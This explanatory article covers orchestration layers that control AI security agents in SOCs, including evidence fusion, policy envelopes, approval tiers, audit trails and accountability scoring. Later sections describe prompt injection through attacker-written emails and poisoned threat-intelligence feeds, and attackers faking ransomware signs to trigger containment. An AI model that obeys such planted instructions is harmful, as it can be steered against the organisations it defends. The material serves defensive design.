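# Orchestration layers for security agents: audit trails, explainability and policy-bounded action

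## What is an orchestration layer for security agents?

An orchestration layer for security agents is the central software between AI agents and the computer systems they help to defend. A security agent is software built on a machine-learning model, usually a large language model, that chooses its own steps in investigating or containing a cyberattack. The orchestration layer gives the agents evidence, checks the actions they propose, carries out the ones it allows, and records what happened. Organisations want such a layer because containment can harm innocent people. For example, an agent that suspends an account may lock an employee out of her work, and somebody will later have to explain why.

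### One alert, from detection to containment

The work takes place in a security operations centre (SOC), which Microsoft defines as a dedicated team or facility for continuous monitoring, analysis and response. For example, someone might sign in to an accountant's email with the right password, at night, from a country where she has never worked. A detection tool compares the sign-in with the account's history and raises an alert. An analyst then has to find out whether the accountant is on holiday or someone has stolen her password. He checks the earlier sign-ins, the activity on her laptop, and the mailbox for new rules that hide or forward invoices, a common sign of payment fraud. If the explanation is harmless, he closes the alert as a false positive. If not, someone contains the attack by suspending the account, ending its open sessions or disconnecting the laptop from the network.

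SOCs do this with several kinds of tool. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects telemetry, the activity records that computers, networks, accounts and cloud services produce, in a central store. Analysts search these records and write rules to detect threats in them. EDR (endpoint detection and response) watches the programs running on each laptop or server and can isolate the machine. XDR (extended detection and response) combines those observations with others from email, accounts and cloud services, so that the night-time sign-in and a strange program on the laptop show up as one incident. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) connects the other tools and runs playbooks, which are fixed sequences of response steps written in advance for one kind of alert. These categories overlap, and Microsoft is bringing SIEM and XDR together in one product,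 according to its *Ignite 2026* (2026).

Security teams usually receive more alerts than their analysts can read. In 2026 the research firm ViB surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners for a company that sells AI for security operations centres (SOCs). According to *Agentic SOC explained*, a guide by Vectra AI, another seller of security software, 74% of respondents' organisations received at least 50 alerts a day and 27% received at least 500. The average organisation left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter.

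### What changes when an agent chooses the steps

A playbook for the accountant's alert might look up the reputation of the internet address, check for a second login factor, and suspend the account if the address is on a blocklist. It runs the same way every time, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw. If the thief rents an address in the accountant's city, the trigger never fires, and the SOC may not notice the gap.

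An agent treats the same alert as a hypothesis. It might read the sign-in history first, find that the accountant signed in from her office twenty minutes earlier, and check the mailbox rules next because travel no longer explains the second sign-in. Different findings would lead it to take different steps. This lets it pursue cases that nobody wrote down in advance, but its verdicts may be wrong or may differ on identical evidence. Vectra AI reports that Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, finds it hard to trust a technology that won't always give the same answer. Vectra AI advises keeping playbooks for well-defined, repetitive work and giving agents the ambiguous cases.

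The change also affects how anyone can justify an action. With a playbook, somebody approved the rule before the alert came, and a reviewer can check whether the facts met it. An agent chooses its steps only during the investigation, so the reviewer has very little to check unless other software records the evidence the agent had and the action it proposed.

### How fast intruders move

The usual argument for agents is that intruders now move faster than people can respond. Most of the figures cited for this come from companies that sell defences and measure something narrower than the headlines suggest.

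CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint detection, measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to their move to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average of 29 minutes and a fastest case of 27 seconds. A second vendor put the average for the same year at 34 minutes. Vectra AI points out that neither company shares its underlying data, so outsiders cannot reconcile the two averages.

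Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to another group, which may install ransomware. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gave the median time to that hand-off as 22 seconds in 2025, against more than eight hours in 2022. The figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which also sells its services to defenders. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which explains much of the drop. The pattern appeared in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The hand-off time does not measure how long a defender has before the damage starts.

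Microsoft (2026), which sells detection tools and agents, reports that a phishing campaign using a kit called EvilTokens took about fourteen days a year ago. More recently, it saw comparable activity unfold in 85 minutes and spread from 10 targeted users to 3,000.

Mandiant also reports that median dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its detection, rose from 11 days to 14. For espionage, and for cases of North Korean IT workers, it was 122 days. Kutscher still traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. An agent that can isolate a laptop in two seconds does little about a spy who has been in an unmonitored router for months. The argument from speed is strongest for ransomware and stolen accounts, but even there it supports fast investigation more directly than containment without human approval. If an agent has already gathered the evidence,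 a person may need only a minute or two to approve suspending an account.

### The four jobs of the layer

*The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes an orchestration layer as a control plane, the part of a system that directs the other parts. Directing security agents consists of four jobs.

The layer supplies the agent with evidence. In the accountant's case, it fetches the sign-in records and the laptop's telemetry and adds threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. The agent's verdict can't account for evidence that never reaches it.

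The orchestration layer limits what the agent can do. To suspend an account, the agent must send the layer a proposal, which the layer checks against rules. Suspension has to be in the action catalogue, the closed list of actions the layer can carry out. The account has to be within the agent's operating envelope, the declared set of assets, times, data and actions within which the agent may act. A rule may also require human approval, for instance when the blast radius (how many systems and people the action would affect) is large.

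The orchestration layer keeps the audit trail, which is the ordered record of evidence, decisions, approvals and actions. Ideally, this record is tamper-evident, so that a reviewer can detect any later change.

The orchestration layer also explains the agent's decisions, first to the analyst who has to approve the suspension and later perhaps to the accountant or a court. A good record can establish that the agent read the sign-in log at 03:14 and that a named analyst approved the suspension at 03:16, but not why the model gave more weight to the foreign address than to the accountant's holiday request. Explaining that requires an account of the model's decision, which is much harder to get right.

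Adimulam and colleagues, who work at Skan AI and use loan applications as their main example, divide the layer differently. A policy unit sets the constraints, a control unit manages execution, a state unit stores checkpoints and activity logs, a knowledge unit connects to outside data, and a quality component validates results. They assign none of these the specific task of explaining a decision. Microsoft calls the corresponding part of its Perception product the "harness" and lists its functions as one control plane, least-privilege access (each agent gets only the permissions its task requires), approval before critical actions, and a log of every action.

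### Ordinary code or a model in charge

"Orchestration" can refer to two different designs. In one, deterministic code routes the work and checks proposed actions. The same input always takes the same route, and an engineer can test each rule before anyone relies on it and later read the rule that stopped an action. In the other, a learned model coordinates the work.

Kojukhov and Bovshover (2026) propose such a design in *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*. They criticise SOAR systems for coordinating responses but not the reasoning that should come first. In their framework, generative AI links agents for detection, hypotheses, context, explanation and governance. When a login looks odd, one agent flags it, another considers whether innocent travel or account theft explains it, and a third adds the user's past behaviour. A "meta-cognitive judgement" function then weighs the uncertainty and the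 disagreement among the agents, and decides whether to act automatically or pass the case to an analyst. A SOAR platform can still carry out the action.

Commercial products mix the two designs. In Perception, an orchestrator agent routes the work and a message bus passes context between agents, while a separate product, Agent 365, handles identity and governance, according to Futurum's *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*. This separation matters because a model that routes work badly wastes time or misses evidence, whereas one that also decides whether a proposal has passed its checks can authorise harm. An attacker may be able to influence that decision by planting misleading text in the logs. Vectra AI reports that, at the 2026 Black Hat conference, engineers from a large online platform said they had abandoned unconstrained agent autonomy for a bounded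 design built with LangGraph, a framework in which developers define the possible steps in advance.

### From NATO's battlefield agent to commercial SOCs

The idea of software that fights intruders on its own is older than today's language-model agents. In 2016 NATO set up a research group to design such an agent for military networks. The result was *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (2019), in which Kott, Théron and colleagues assumed that malware had already reached the computers of a vehicle, ship or drone, that the enemy might be jamming communications, and that nobody aboard had the skill or time to respond. The agent's five main functions are sensing the state of its surroundings, planning and selecting actions, executing them, collaborating with other agents, and learning.

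The agent may delete or quarantine software, but only on the computer where it resides and only under rules of engagement. Kott and colleagues accepted that it might break a friendly machine, and weighed that risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. They wanted a remote controller to be able to observe, direct and modify the agent's actions, but expected the link to be down often. That unreliable link is the main difference from the commercial layer. A jammed vehicle cannot depend on a central defence, so the limits have to be built into the agent, whereas a company can usually count on its network and can keep the limits in separate software that every action has to pass through.

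Commercial SOCs automated with playbooks. In 2023 Microsoft introduced automatic attack disruption, which stops ransomware and email fraud in progress without waiting for an analyst, so autonomous containment was on the market before the current agents. According to Vectra AI, the earliest datable public use of "agentic SOC" is a cloud vendor's blog post from April 2025. The research firm Gartner named the product category "AI SOC Agents" that October.

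### What SOCs run in late 2026

Microsoft announced Perception in July 2026 and made it generally available in November. Its "red" agents simulate attacks, "blue" agents triage and investigate alerts, and "green" agents fix weaknesses. Microsoft says the triage agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, its detection product.

According to Microsoft's documentation from earlier in 2026, that agent closes alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves an incident open for an analyst if it judges the threat to be real. Its required permissions let it read security data and manage alerts, but not suspend an account or isolate a machine, so it cannot contain a threat. However, if it mistakenly closes an alert about a real attack, an analyst may never look at it. The agent attaches a written explanation and a diagram of its steps to every verdict, so a SOC can review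 a sample of closed cases.

A separate investigation agent reconstructs the attack and recommends containment, and the security team approves critical actions. Which actions count as critical depends on the set-up. The United Nations University reviewed what Microsoft had disclosed during the public preview and noted that high-impact actions "can require" approval, which does not mean they always do.

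Other products go further and can act autonomously. Microsoft says its "vulnerability shielding", which is in preview and on by default, applies temporary protections to systems that still lack a patch, and does so autonomously during an active attack. In July 2026, the security company Blackpoint Cyber began selling an agent that autonomously contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

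Most customers are more cautious than that. In the ViB survey, 40% of respondents already ran AI in the SOC. Of those teams, 57% had a human review every verdict before closure. The survey asked separately what the AI was allowed to do:

| What the AI may do | Share of teams running AI in the SOC |
|---|---|
| Read and triage only | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a human carries out | 44% |
| Carry out low-risk actions itself | 30% |
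| Carry out low- and medium-risk actions itself | 13% |

So 43% let the software take at least some actions without waiting for a person, far more than claims of universal human approval suggest. The sample may overstate adoption because of who paid for the survey. Vectra AI reports that Gartner put the market penetration of AI SOC agents at only 1% to 5% in June 2026, but Gartner was rating a single product category, while the survey counted any AI in the SOC.

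The teams running AI also estimated how often its verdicts matched those of experienced analysts. Only 30% put the figure at 90% or more, while 44% put it between 70% and 89%, and 22% between 50% and 69%. At 80% agreement, experienced analysts in a SOC with 500 alerts a day would disagree with about 100 verdicts a day.

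## How does the layer combine telemetry with threat intelligence?

The accountant's night-time sign-in leaves traces in several systems. The sign-in service logs the password check, her laptop logs the programs that ran, the firewall logs the network connections, and the mail server stores any new forwarding rule. Each system uses its own format and clock, and may identify her by a different name. None of these records shows whether a known criminal group uses the foreign address, or whether she told her manager about a trip. The orchestration layer has to combine all this into one case before an agent can do much with it.

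### From raw records to a case

The layer first obtains telemetry, usually by querying the tools that already collect it. In a reference design from Google Cloud, for example, the agents look up alerts in the SIEM, enrich them from a threat-intelligence service, check for errors in cloud settings with a third tool, and fetch the history of running programs from the EDR product.

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how an organisation's choice of logs affects how much of an attack investigators can establish. The study used published reports to reconstruct 56 intrusions by skilled, patient attackers, and simulated 16.4 million log records, of which less than 0.07% came from the attacks. In controlled tests, the full logs held enough evidence to establish 97.3% of the attackers' actions. Logs from the computers alone supported 85.3%, and network logs alone supported 37.3%.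 With each type of log kept for a limited period, the figure was 65.3%.

Next, the layer translates the records into a common event format. One product may record the accountant by her email address and another by an employee number, in fields with different names. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) offers a shared set of data types, a dictionary of attributes and a taxonomy of events, according to the Linux Foundation, which hosts the project. A sign-in from any product becomes an authentication event, with the user, the source address and the time in the same fields. An agent can then search every source in the same way.

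AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* goes further and claims that AI doesn't misinterpret data in this format. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, helped found OCSF and sells services that use it. A shared format removes translation errors, but an agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from a well-labelled record. A more modest benefit is that OCSF version 1.8.0, from March 2026, has fields for AI operations, so a SOC can store records about its agents in the same format as the records those agents read.

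AWS also expected the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, to ratify OCSF as an international standard by June 2026. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) of its June meeting does not list OCSF among the approved texts. ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026) shows that the United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco were still proposing a tenth revision of the draft in late August, partly to fix its catalogue of event classes. Russia had submitted a paper on "critical issues" in the draft a day earlier. Companies can use OCSF without the ITU's approval.

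The layer then has to match identities and clocks. The email address, the employee number and the laptop's account name must all lead to the same accountant, and an internal network address must lead to the machine that held it at that minute. Wang and colleagues found that 70.1% of the attacker actions that the full logs could support required linking at least two records. For example, one record may show that process number 4312 created a file, while another shows which program had that number. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so the match also depends on the clocks.

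Enrichment adds what the organisation knows about its own machines and people. In the Russian trade press article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, Antipov (2026) points out that the same suspicious activity calls for different responses on an employee's laptop, a backup server and a payment system. The layer therefore needs to add each machine's purpose, its owner, the systems that depend on it, and the consequences of stopping it.

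The agent also needs the list of planned changes. If a new service appears on ten servers at once, the agent should check it against the approved requests to install software. In a company that installs first and tells the security team later, Antipov expects the agent either to raise constant false alarms or to eventually mistake a real attack for engineers at work. In the accountant's case, the useful records would be an approved holiday or a request for a new phone.

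Many practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found this kind of context very useful, particularly under time pressure. One gave a language model the manual for a wireless controller along with its log, because the log format was unfamiliar. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated the triage of "impossible traveler" alerts, which are triggered when one account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

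Finally, the layer compares the case with outside threat intelligence. It might look up the foreign address, the domain in a forwarding rule and the digital fingerprint of any new file. A match on the address may be weak evidence, since criminals often rent an address for only a few days and the next customer may be harmless.

Some threat intelligence comes as written reports instead of lists. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a demonstration at a telecom company in which a coordinator divided questions between two agents. One searched threat reports for passages similar in meaning to the question, and the other queried a database for the severity scores of known vulnerabilities. The company's security chief planned to investigate the approach further, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how well it works.

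### Shared names for attacks and defences

These comparisons are much easier if everyone uses the same names. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a knowledge base of attackers' methods based on real intrusions. In ATT&CK, a "tactic" is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a network, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it, such as phishing. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for corporate systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). If an alert and a threat report both include ATT&CK's number for the use of stolen cloud accounts, the layer can connect them even if their wording differs.

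Names in ATT&CK can change between versions. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", so the old label on a case has no single equivalent in the new version. The layer should therefore record the ATT&CK version used for each finding.

D3FEND, also from MITRE, catalogues more than 200 defensive techniques in seven categories, according to ServiceNow's *MITRE D3FEND framework*, and links them to the attack techniques they counter. An agent that detects the use of a stolen account can follow these links to measures such as locking the account. MITRE's *D3FEND Resources* show that the July 2026 release uses the April version of ATT&CK, so the links lag behind the newest techniques. D3FEND also can't indicate whether locking the account is worth the disruption.

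Organisations exchange intelligence in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a machine-readable language for describing threats. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for transporting it, according to *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression* by the standards body OASIS. OASIS approved version 2.1 of both in June 2021. A STIX file might describe a domain, a phishing campaign and a criminal group as separate objects, and state how they relate. An indicator, such as a suspicious address, has a date from which it is valid and may have an expiry date and a confidence rating, so the layer can discard old entries automatically. However, a file can be valid STIX and still wrongly list a harmless address as malicious.

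Shared names also make it easy to overrate a citation. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that the Cognitive SOC system turned 1,000 alerts from a test dataset into written accounts and achieved 99.6% "evidence linkage". The links went to ATT&CK, Sigma (a shared format for detection rules) or CVE (the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). A link to ATT&CK can help a reader find out what phishing is, but the account has to cite the organisation's own records to show that someone phished the accountant.

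### A runtime built around scope and evidence

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestration layer that requires such citations, designed for banks and other financial firms. A "runtime" is the software in which the agents run. The design addresses a mismatch of authority, since one analyst may type a question, but the agent that answers it reads the bank's confidential records and may start work that binds the whole bank.

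The runtime creates a Security Context for all work that enters it, whether from an analyst's chat, an alert, a schedule or another program. The Security Context is a typed object, with a fixed set of fields that each accept only one kind of value. The fields identify the organisation, the user and the user's role. They also list the data, tools and document collections that the agents may use, and specify the highest classification of material they may see. Other fields record where the work came from, when the Context was created and when it expires.

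Nothing can change the Security Context while the work is in progress. The runtime may give a component a narrower version of it, but never a broader one. If the Context is missing, the runtime refuses the request. Software often treats a missing restriction as no restriction, so a single forgotten setting can expose everything.

The runtime checks the Context at eight boundaries:

| When an agent or user tries to... | the runtime checks... |
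|---|---|
| Start an agent | Role and permitted tools |
| Retrieve a document | Permitted collections and classification |
| Query a knowledge graph | Permitted parts of the graph |
| Call a tool | Permitted tools and the format of the request |
| Read or write memory | Organisation and data scope |
| Produce a finding | Classification and rules on citing evidence |
| Produce a report | Which findings and regulatory templates it may use |
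| View something on screen | Role and data scope |

The runtime logs every refusal with the rule that caused it. It also adds a separate file to the model's instructions, which describes the organisation's assets, terminology and escalation contacts. This file grants no permissions, so text that leads the model to request more access doesn't grant that access.

Fatouros and colleagues illustrate the result with a suspicious email that appears to come from client X and asks the bank to transfer €184,000. The threat-intelligence agent queries the SIEM for the alert, fetches the message headers and looks up the sender's domain. It also retrieves the client's profile and the bank's playbook for impersonation. It then classifies the email as a probable impersonation, with medium severity and a confidence of 0.71.

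The finding cites as evidence the message in the mail store, the alert, and a profile of the language the client normally uses. It also lists every tool call and every document the agent retrieved. The agent recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice under the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance. The bank can reverse both steps. Work then stops until an analyst countersigns.

That countersignature is the middle of three tiers. Agents may do reversible lookups and triage on their own, while severe or hard-to-reverse actions need a named person's approval and a written justification. The main agent chooses the tier based on the action's type and reversibility and the finding's severity and confidence. So although fixed rules limit what the agents can reach, a learned model still influences whether a human reviews the result.

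The finding contains references to the evidence instead of copies. This keeps the client's email in the mail store, under the mail store's access rules, and lets people share the finding without spreading confidential text. But a reference is useful only while the original exists. If the bank deletes mail after a year, later reviewers won't be able to read the email that the finding cites.

A valid reference may also fail to support the claim. The example cites T1566.002, the ATT&CK ID for phishing with a link, although the summary mentions only a request for money. The runtime rejects a finding with missing fields or an unresolvable Security Context, but these checks do not test whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

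The whole runtime is a design with no production results, and Fatouros and colleagues haven't yet run their planned evaluation. It would cover six tasks on synthetic data with at least three model set-ups, one of which is a stub that returns prepared answers. To pass, the runtime must refuse every out-of-scope request in the test, and at least 95% of findings must have their evidence and source fields filled in. At least 90% of the claims in reports must also link to a finding or a piece of evidence. A language model would judge this, and people would check a sample.

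Wang and colleagues tested how well agents find and cite evidence, using other software. They gave each agent three leads, two of them harmless, and let it search the logs and write a report. Across eleven models and seven log conditions, the agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the available logs could support, but their reports cited enough evidence for only 25.0% of those actions.

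With full logs, GPT-6-Astra retrieved sufficient evidence for 80.3% of the actions, compared with 59.0% for MiniMax-M3 and 16.4% for a fixed set of searches based on the leads. But agents do not always cite the evidence they retrieve, so a reviewer who follows only the citations may wrongly conclude that the agent had no basis for a claim. The layer should keep a list of everything the agent retrieved, as well as what it cited.

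### A multi-agent system in a 5G core

In InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the research arm of the telecom operator Orange, describes a system that has been used in real operations. It protects a 5G core, the central part of a mobile network that manages connections and routes traffic. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), also by Berroubache, appears to describe the same system.

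Falco, a monitoring tool, records the requests programs make to the operating system. An Isolation Forest, a fairly simple model that detects unusual data, then scores each sample on 17 features. Only samples that score above a threshold go to the language-model agents, because sending every event would be too slow and expensive. The system reduces the rest to summary statistics and discards them.

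Five agents handle the unusual samples. A triage agent classifies the event and decides whether it is new, with help from a context agent that supplies the equipment inventory, the network layout and recent incidents. If the event is new, a detection-engineering agent drafts a rule to catch it next time, while a response agent proposes containment. Both go to a reviewer agent, which consults safety rules written in code and approves each proposal, rejects it or escalates it to an analyst.

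The agents send each other references to context instead of copies, much as in the design for banks. An agent fetches a record when it needs it, and the server holding the record checks whether that agent may see it. Every agent therefore sees a change to the inventory immediately, but a reviewer who follows the same reference a month later may see a different inventory from the one the agent saw, unless somebody saved a copy.

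All the messages about one event share a trace number. According to CNCF, Berroubache once used this number to collect every log entry behind an automated decision and walked a colleague through them in about fifteen minutes. He estimates that this would have taken a day without the number.

Berroubache reports that the system cut both mean time to detect and mean time to respond by about 40%. It also produced more than 80 detection rules, and the human work per rule fell from about three hours to fifteen minutes. The figures, which no outside party measured, come from the platform's internal benchmark and the operator's own incident metrics, which compare the system with its predecessor on the same classes of incident.

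The person who built the system reported an encouraging 40% cut in response time, but the figure is hard to interpret. InfoQ gives no absolute times, number of incidents or count of harmful or mistaken actions. The new system also introduced the anomaly filter, the agents and dozens of new rules together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the agents. The scale is slightly unclear too, because the article gives both "ten to twenty" and "fifteen to twenty" monitored network functions. In June 2026, CNCF still described the system as being in active development, with a rollout under way. A month later, Berroubache called it a current production pattern.

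### Missing logs, wrong clocks and poisoned text

An agent may find no trace of an attack because the logs are incomplete. If the firewall's records never arrived, Antipov writes, the agent can't determine whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server, and a more powerful model won't help. Attackers sometimes delete records to hide their activity. The filter in the 5G system creates a similar gap because attacks that resemble ordinary traffic never reach the agents.

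Missing logs can also cause an agent to miss evidence it still has. In one of the reconstructed intrusions, Wang and colleagues had an agent investigate a malicious file on a web server. With full logs, it found the records that identified the program behind the file. When they removed the network logs, those records were still there, but the agent never retrieved them. It queried an unavailable web log instead, although it had received a list of the available sources at the start.

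A SOC that tracks only the average could easily miss this problem. Among actions that both sets of logs could support, removing the network logs lowered the share with sufficient citations only slightly across all eleven models, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the reports lost sufficient citations for 35.5% of the actions that had them before, and gained them for others.

The layer can return different answers for "no matching records" and "no data from this source for that period". It could also refuse to close an alert as harmless while a source that matters to the case is sending no data. Fatouros and colleagues include part of this in their design, where each connection to another system regularly reports whether it is working.

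Wrong clocks can put records in the wrong order even when none are missing. Suppose the accountant's laptop records a strange program starting at 03:05, and the sign-in service records the foreign sign-in at 03:10. It looks as if the program stole her password. But if the laptop's clock is ten minutes slow, the program started at 03:15, after the thief had signed in. The SOC would then have to look elsewhere for the theft, perhaps in an old phishing email. Antipov also mentions servers that record local time without a time zone, which can shift events by hours and make an ordinary day's work look like impossible travel.

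A language model makes this worse in one respect, because it can write a convincing story around any sequence of events. The layer should compare each record's timestamp with its arrival time and warn the agent when a machine's clock drifts. When two events are closer together than the likely clock error, the layer should leave their order undetermined in the case.

The hardest of these problems is handling text from outside sources. Agents read emails, file names, web pages and threat reports, and an attacker may have written any of them. The text may make false claims, such as that a criminal's server belongs to a harmless company, or the reverse. It may also contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives its own instructions and the evidence as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that it should only have examined.

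The Security Context doesn't prevent either, because the agent has permission to read the poisoned text. Fatouros and colleagues acknowledge this and add software that looks for injected instructions, strict formats for tool requests, a named source for every claim, and human review. Agentra, another system, screens the intelligence it retrieves. In the design for banks, an analyst must also countersign anything that enters the organisation's long-term memory, where a false claim could affect many later cases.

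That last safeguard is incomplete. When a threat-intelligence feed changes, the runtime updates its searchable index in the lowest tier, without human approval, so a false entry can reach every agent that searches the index. Reviewing each entry by hand would be impractical because feeds change all day. A more workable rule would let outside intelligence start an investigation but require support from the organisation's own telemetry before containment. In the accountant's case, a feed listing the foreign address as criminal would justify checking her mailbox, and finding a new rule there that forwards her invoices to a stranger would justify suspending the account.

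## How can a policy say when and where an agent may act?

Whether the agent may suspend the accountant's account depends on a policy written before the alert arrived, however strong the evidence against the foreign sign-in. The policy's author had to decide which accounts the agent may act on, when, and how, without knowing which case would come up.

Makers of self-driving cars, who face a similar problem, declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is built to drive itself, such as dry motorways in daylight. Outside those conditions, the car has to hand over to a person or stop safely. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts this idea to software that stops cyberattacks from spreading. It also borrows other parts of the rules for self-driving cars, including named responsible parties, event recorders and a way to divide losses after an accident.

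They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. A car crashes in one place, but a mistaken containment can affect many companies that share a cloud service. Security agents also depend on long chains of other firms' software, and attackers may target the agents' logs and the limits on what they may do.

### An envelope of permitted combinations

SecODD describes an action by the kind of asset it affects (A), the time (T), the sensitivity of the data (D) and the response (P). The operating envelope is a set of permitted combinations of these:

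ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P

The right-hand side stands for every possible combination, and the symbol ⊆ means that the envelope contains only some of them.

For example, a small company might distinguish three kinds of asset (staff laptops, staff accounts and the production servers that run its live services), three kinds of time (normal operation, maintenance and a change freeze) and two kinds of data (ordinary and sensitive). SecODD names seven responses: observe, alert, throttle, isolate, revoke, terminate and modify policy. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 7 = 126 combinations of asset, time, data and response.

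Suppose the company lets the agent observe and raise alerts everywhere, which covers 36 combinations. During normal operation, and where only ordinary data is involved, the agent may also throttle or isolate a staff laptop and revoke a staff account's access. That adds three combinations, so the policy allows 39 and the orchestration layer has to refuse the other 87.

Four separate lists of permitted values would allow combinations that the policy forbids. Production servers would be on the asset list because the agent may observe them, and isolation would be on the response list because the agent may isolate laptops. A program that checked each list in turn would therefore let the agent isolate a production server. In this example, it would permit 90 combinations instead of 39.

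A list of forbidden combinations would also be risky. Its author would have to think of all 87, and the layer would permit any that she forgot. If the company later added cloud build servers as a fourth kind of asset, it would create 42 new combinations, and the old list would forbid none of them. The agent could then rewrite access policies on those servers during a change freeze. If the layer instead denies everything the policy does not list, the agent has to ask a person about any forgotten combination, which may be slow but doesn't break anything by itself.

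The sample policy in SecODD leaves some cases unlisted. It authorises action on non-production computers and on accounts in a test environment, but requires two people's approval for production access roles and customer-facing services. An accountant's ordinary account is in neither group, so with denial as the default, the agent can't suspend it unless someone widens the policy. The sample is also inconsistent about revoking access, which it permits for test accounts but omits from its authorised responses.

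### Exceptions for severe incidents

A fixed envelope may be too narrow in an emergency, so SecODD adds an exception rule that can temporarily permit an action the envelope forbids. In an example from Kang and colleagues, the rule might let the agent isolate a production server when there is both a strong sign of ransomware and a fresh attestation (a recent signed statement about a system's condition).

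The exception rule needs more protection than the rest of the policy because it applies when the evidence looks worst, and attackers can produce alarming evidence on purpose. Someone who wants a hospital's server offline could rename a few thousand files so that the agent shuts the server off. And if the agent's own model rates the severity, the agent can widen its authority by mistake. It would be safer for fixed code to read the severity from separate detectors, and for the exception to expire after a few minutes.

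### Four control states

The envelope determines which actions the agent may take, but different actions also need different amounts of supervision. SecODD defines four control states for this purpose:

| Control state | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose actions for a person to approve | A playbook waits for an analyst's sign-off |
| Reversible automated | Act alone if it can undo the action within a set time | Quarantine a machine for a few minutes |
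| High-impact automated | Take serious actions that someone authorised in advance and must review afterwards | Freeze the account that a critical program uses |
| Halt | Keep only the minimum authority needed for safety | An operator suspends the agent |

Alarms, overrides and failed software checks can move the agent between states. The halt has to work through at least two independent channels, so that an intruder who blocks one can't keep the agent running. If a rehearsed rollback fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until the organisation repeats the test.

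The organisation's duties also grow with the agent's authority. An advisory agent needs only ordinary AI governance. An agent that takes reversible actions also needs a risk assessment, logging, and tested override and rollback. High-impact actions require all of this, plus independent validation, financial cover for damage, and reports to a registry.

### The chance that a person can step in

A person can supervise an automatic action only if she can intervene before it does damage. Kang and colleagues define P_int as the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time, given the agent's control state and when it acts. They would estimate this from logs of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, records of who was on call, and the availability of override channels.

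Suppose a SOC sets the limit at two minutes and runs 20 drills by day and 20 at night. If staff succeed in 19 of the daytime drills and 12 at night, the estimates are 0.95 and 0.60. The SOC might then let the agent take high-impact actions only by day. But 20 drills don't give a precise estimate. A team with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed in 19 or more drills about 7% of the time.

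P_int also says nothing about judgement. A team that reaches the controls in ten seconds but never questions the agent would score very well.

### A migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two invented incidents. In one, an agent sees a critical application server renaming large numbers of files, a possible sign that ransomware is encrypting them. It isolates the server, ends open sessions and freezes a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. But engineers were moving data in an approved migration, and the agent's response disrupts a customer-facing service.

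The audit finds that the action was outside the envelope because the layer had no information about the migration. The other checks pass: the evidence is complete enough, staff could have overridden the agent in time, and the rollback works. The organisation that deployed the agent is mainly responsible because it had not connected its records of planned changes to the layer. Kang and colleagues also identify gaps in the supplier's work and in the infrastructure provider's delivery of logs.

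They summarise the deploying organisation's accountability with a formula:

L = α·[outside envelope] + β·(1 − P_int) + γ·[safe-harbour condition broken]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The safe-harbour conditions are a set of precautions, such as keeping tamper-evident logs. The weights α, β and γ are a policy choice, and Kang and colleagues give no values for them. For illustration, take weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a P_int of 0.9:

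L = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.53

If the agent had made the same mistake on an ordinary day, inside its envelope, L would be only 0.03, even with an equally long outage. L measures whether the agreed controls were in place, not whether the action was right or how much harm it did. Kang and colleagues present it as a guide for examining the evidence, not a way to calculate damages.

An organisation could also easily lower its own score by writing a very wide envelope, so that its agent rarely acts outside it, or by changing the weights. Setting the weights to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, for example, lowers the migration's score from 0.53 to 0.11. Someone who gains nothing from a low score should therefore approve both the envelope and the weights.

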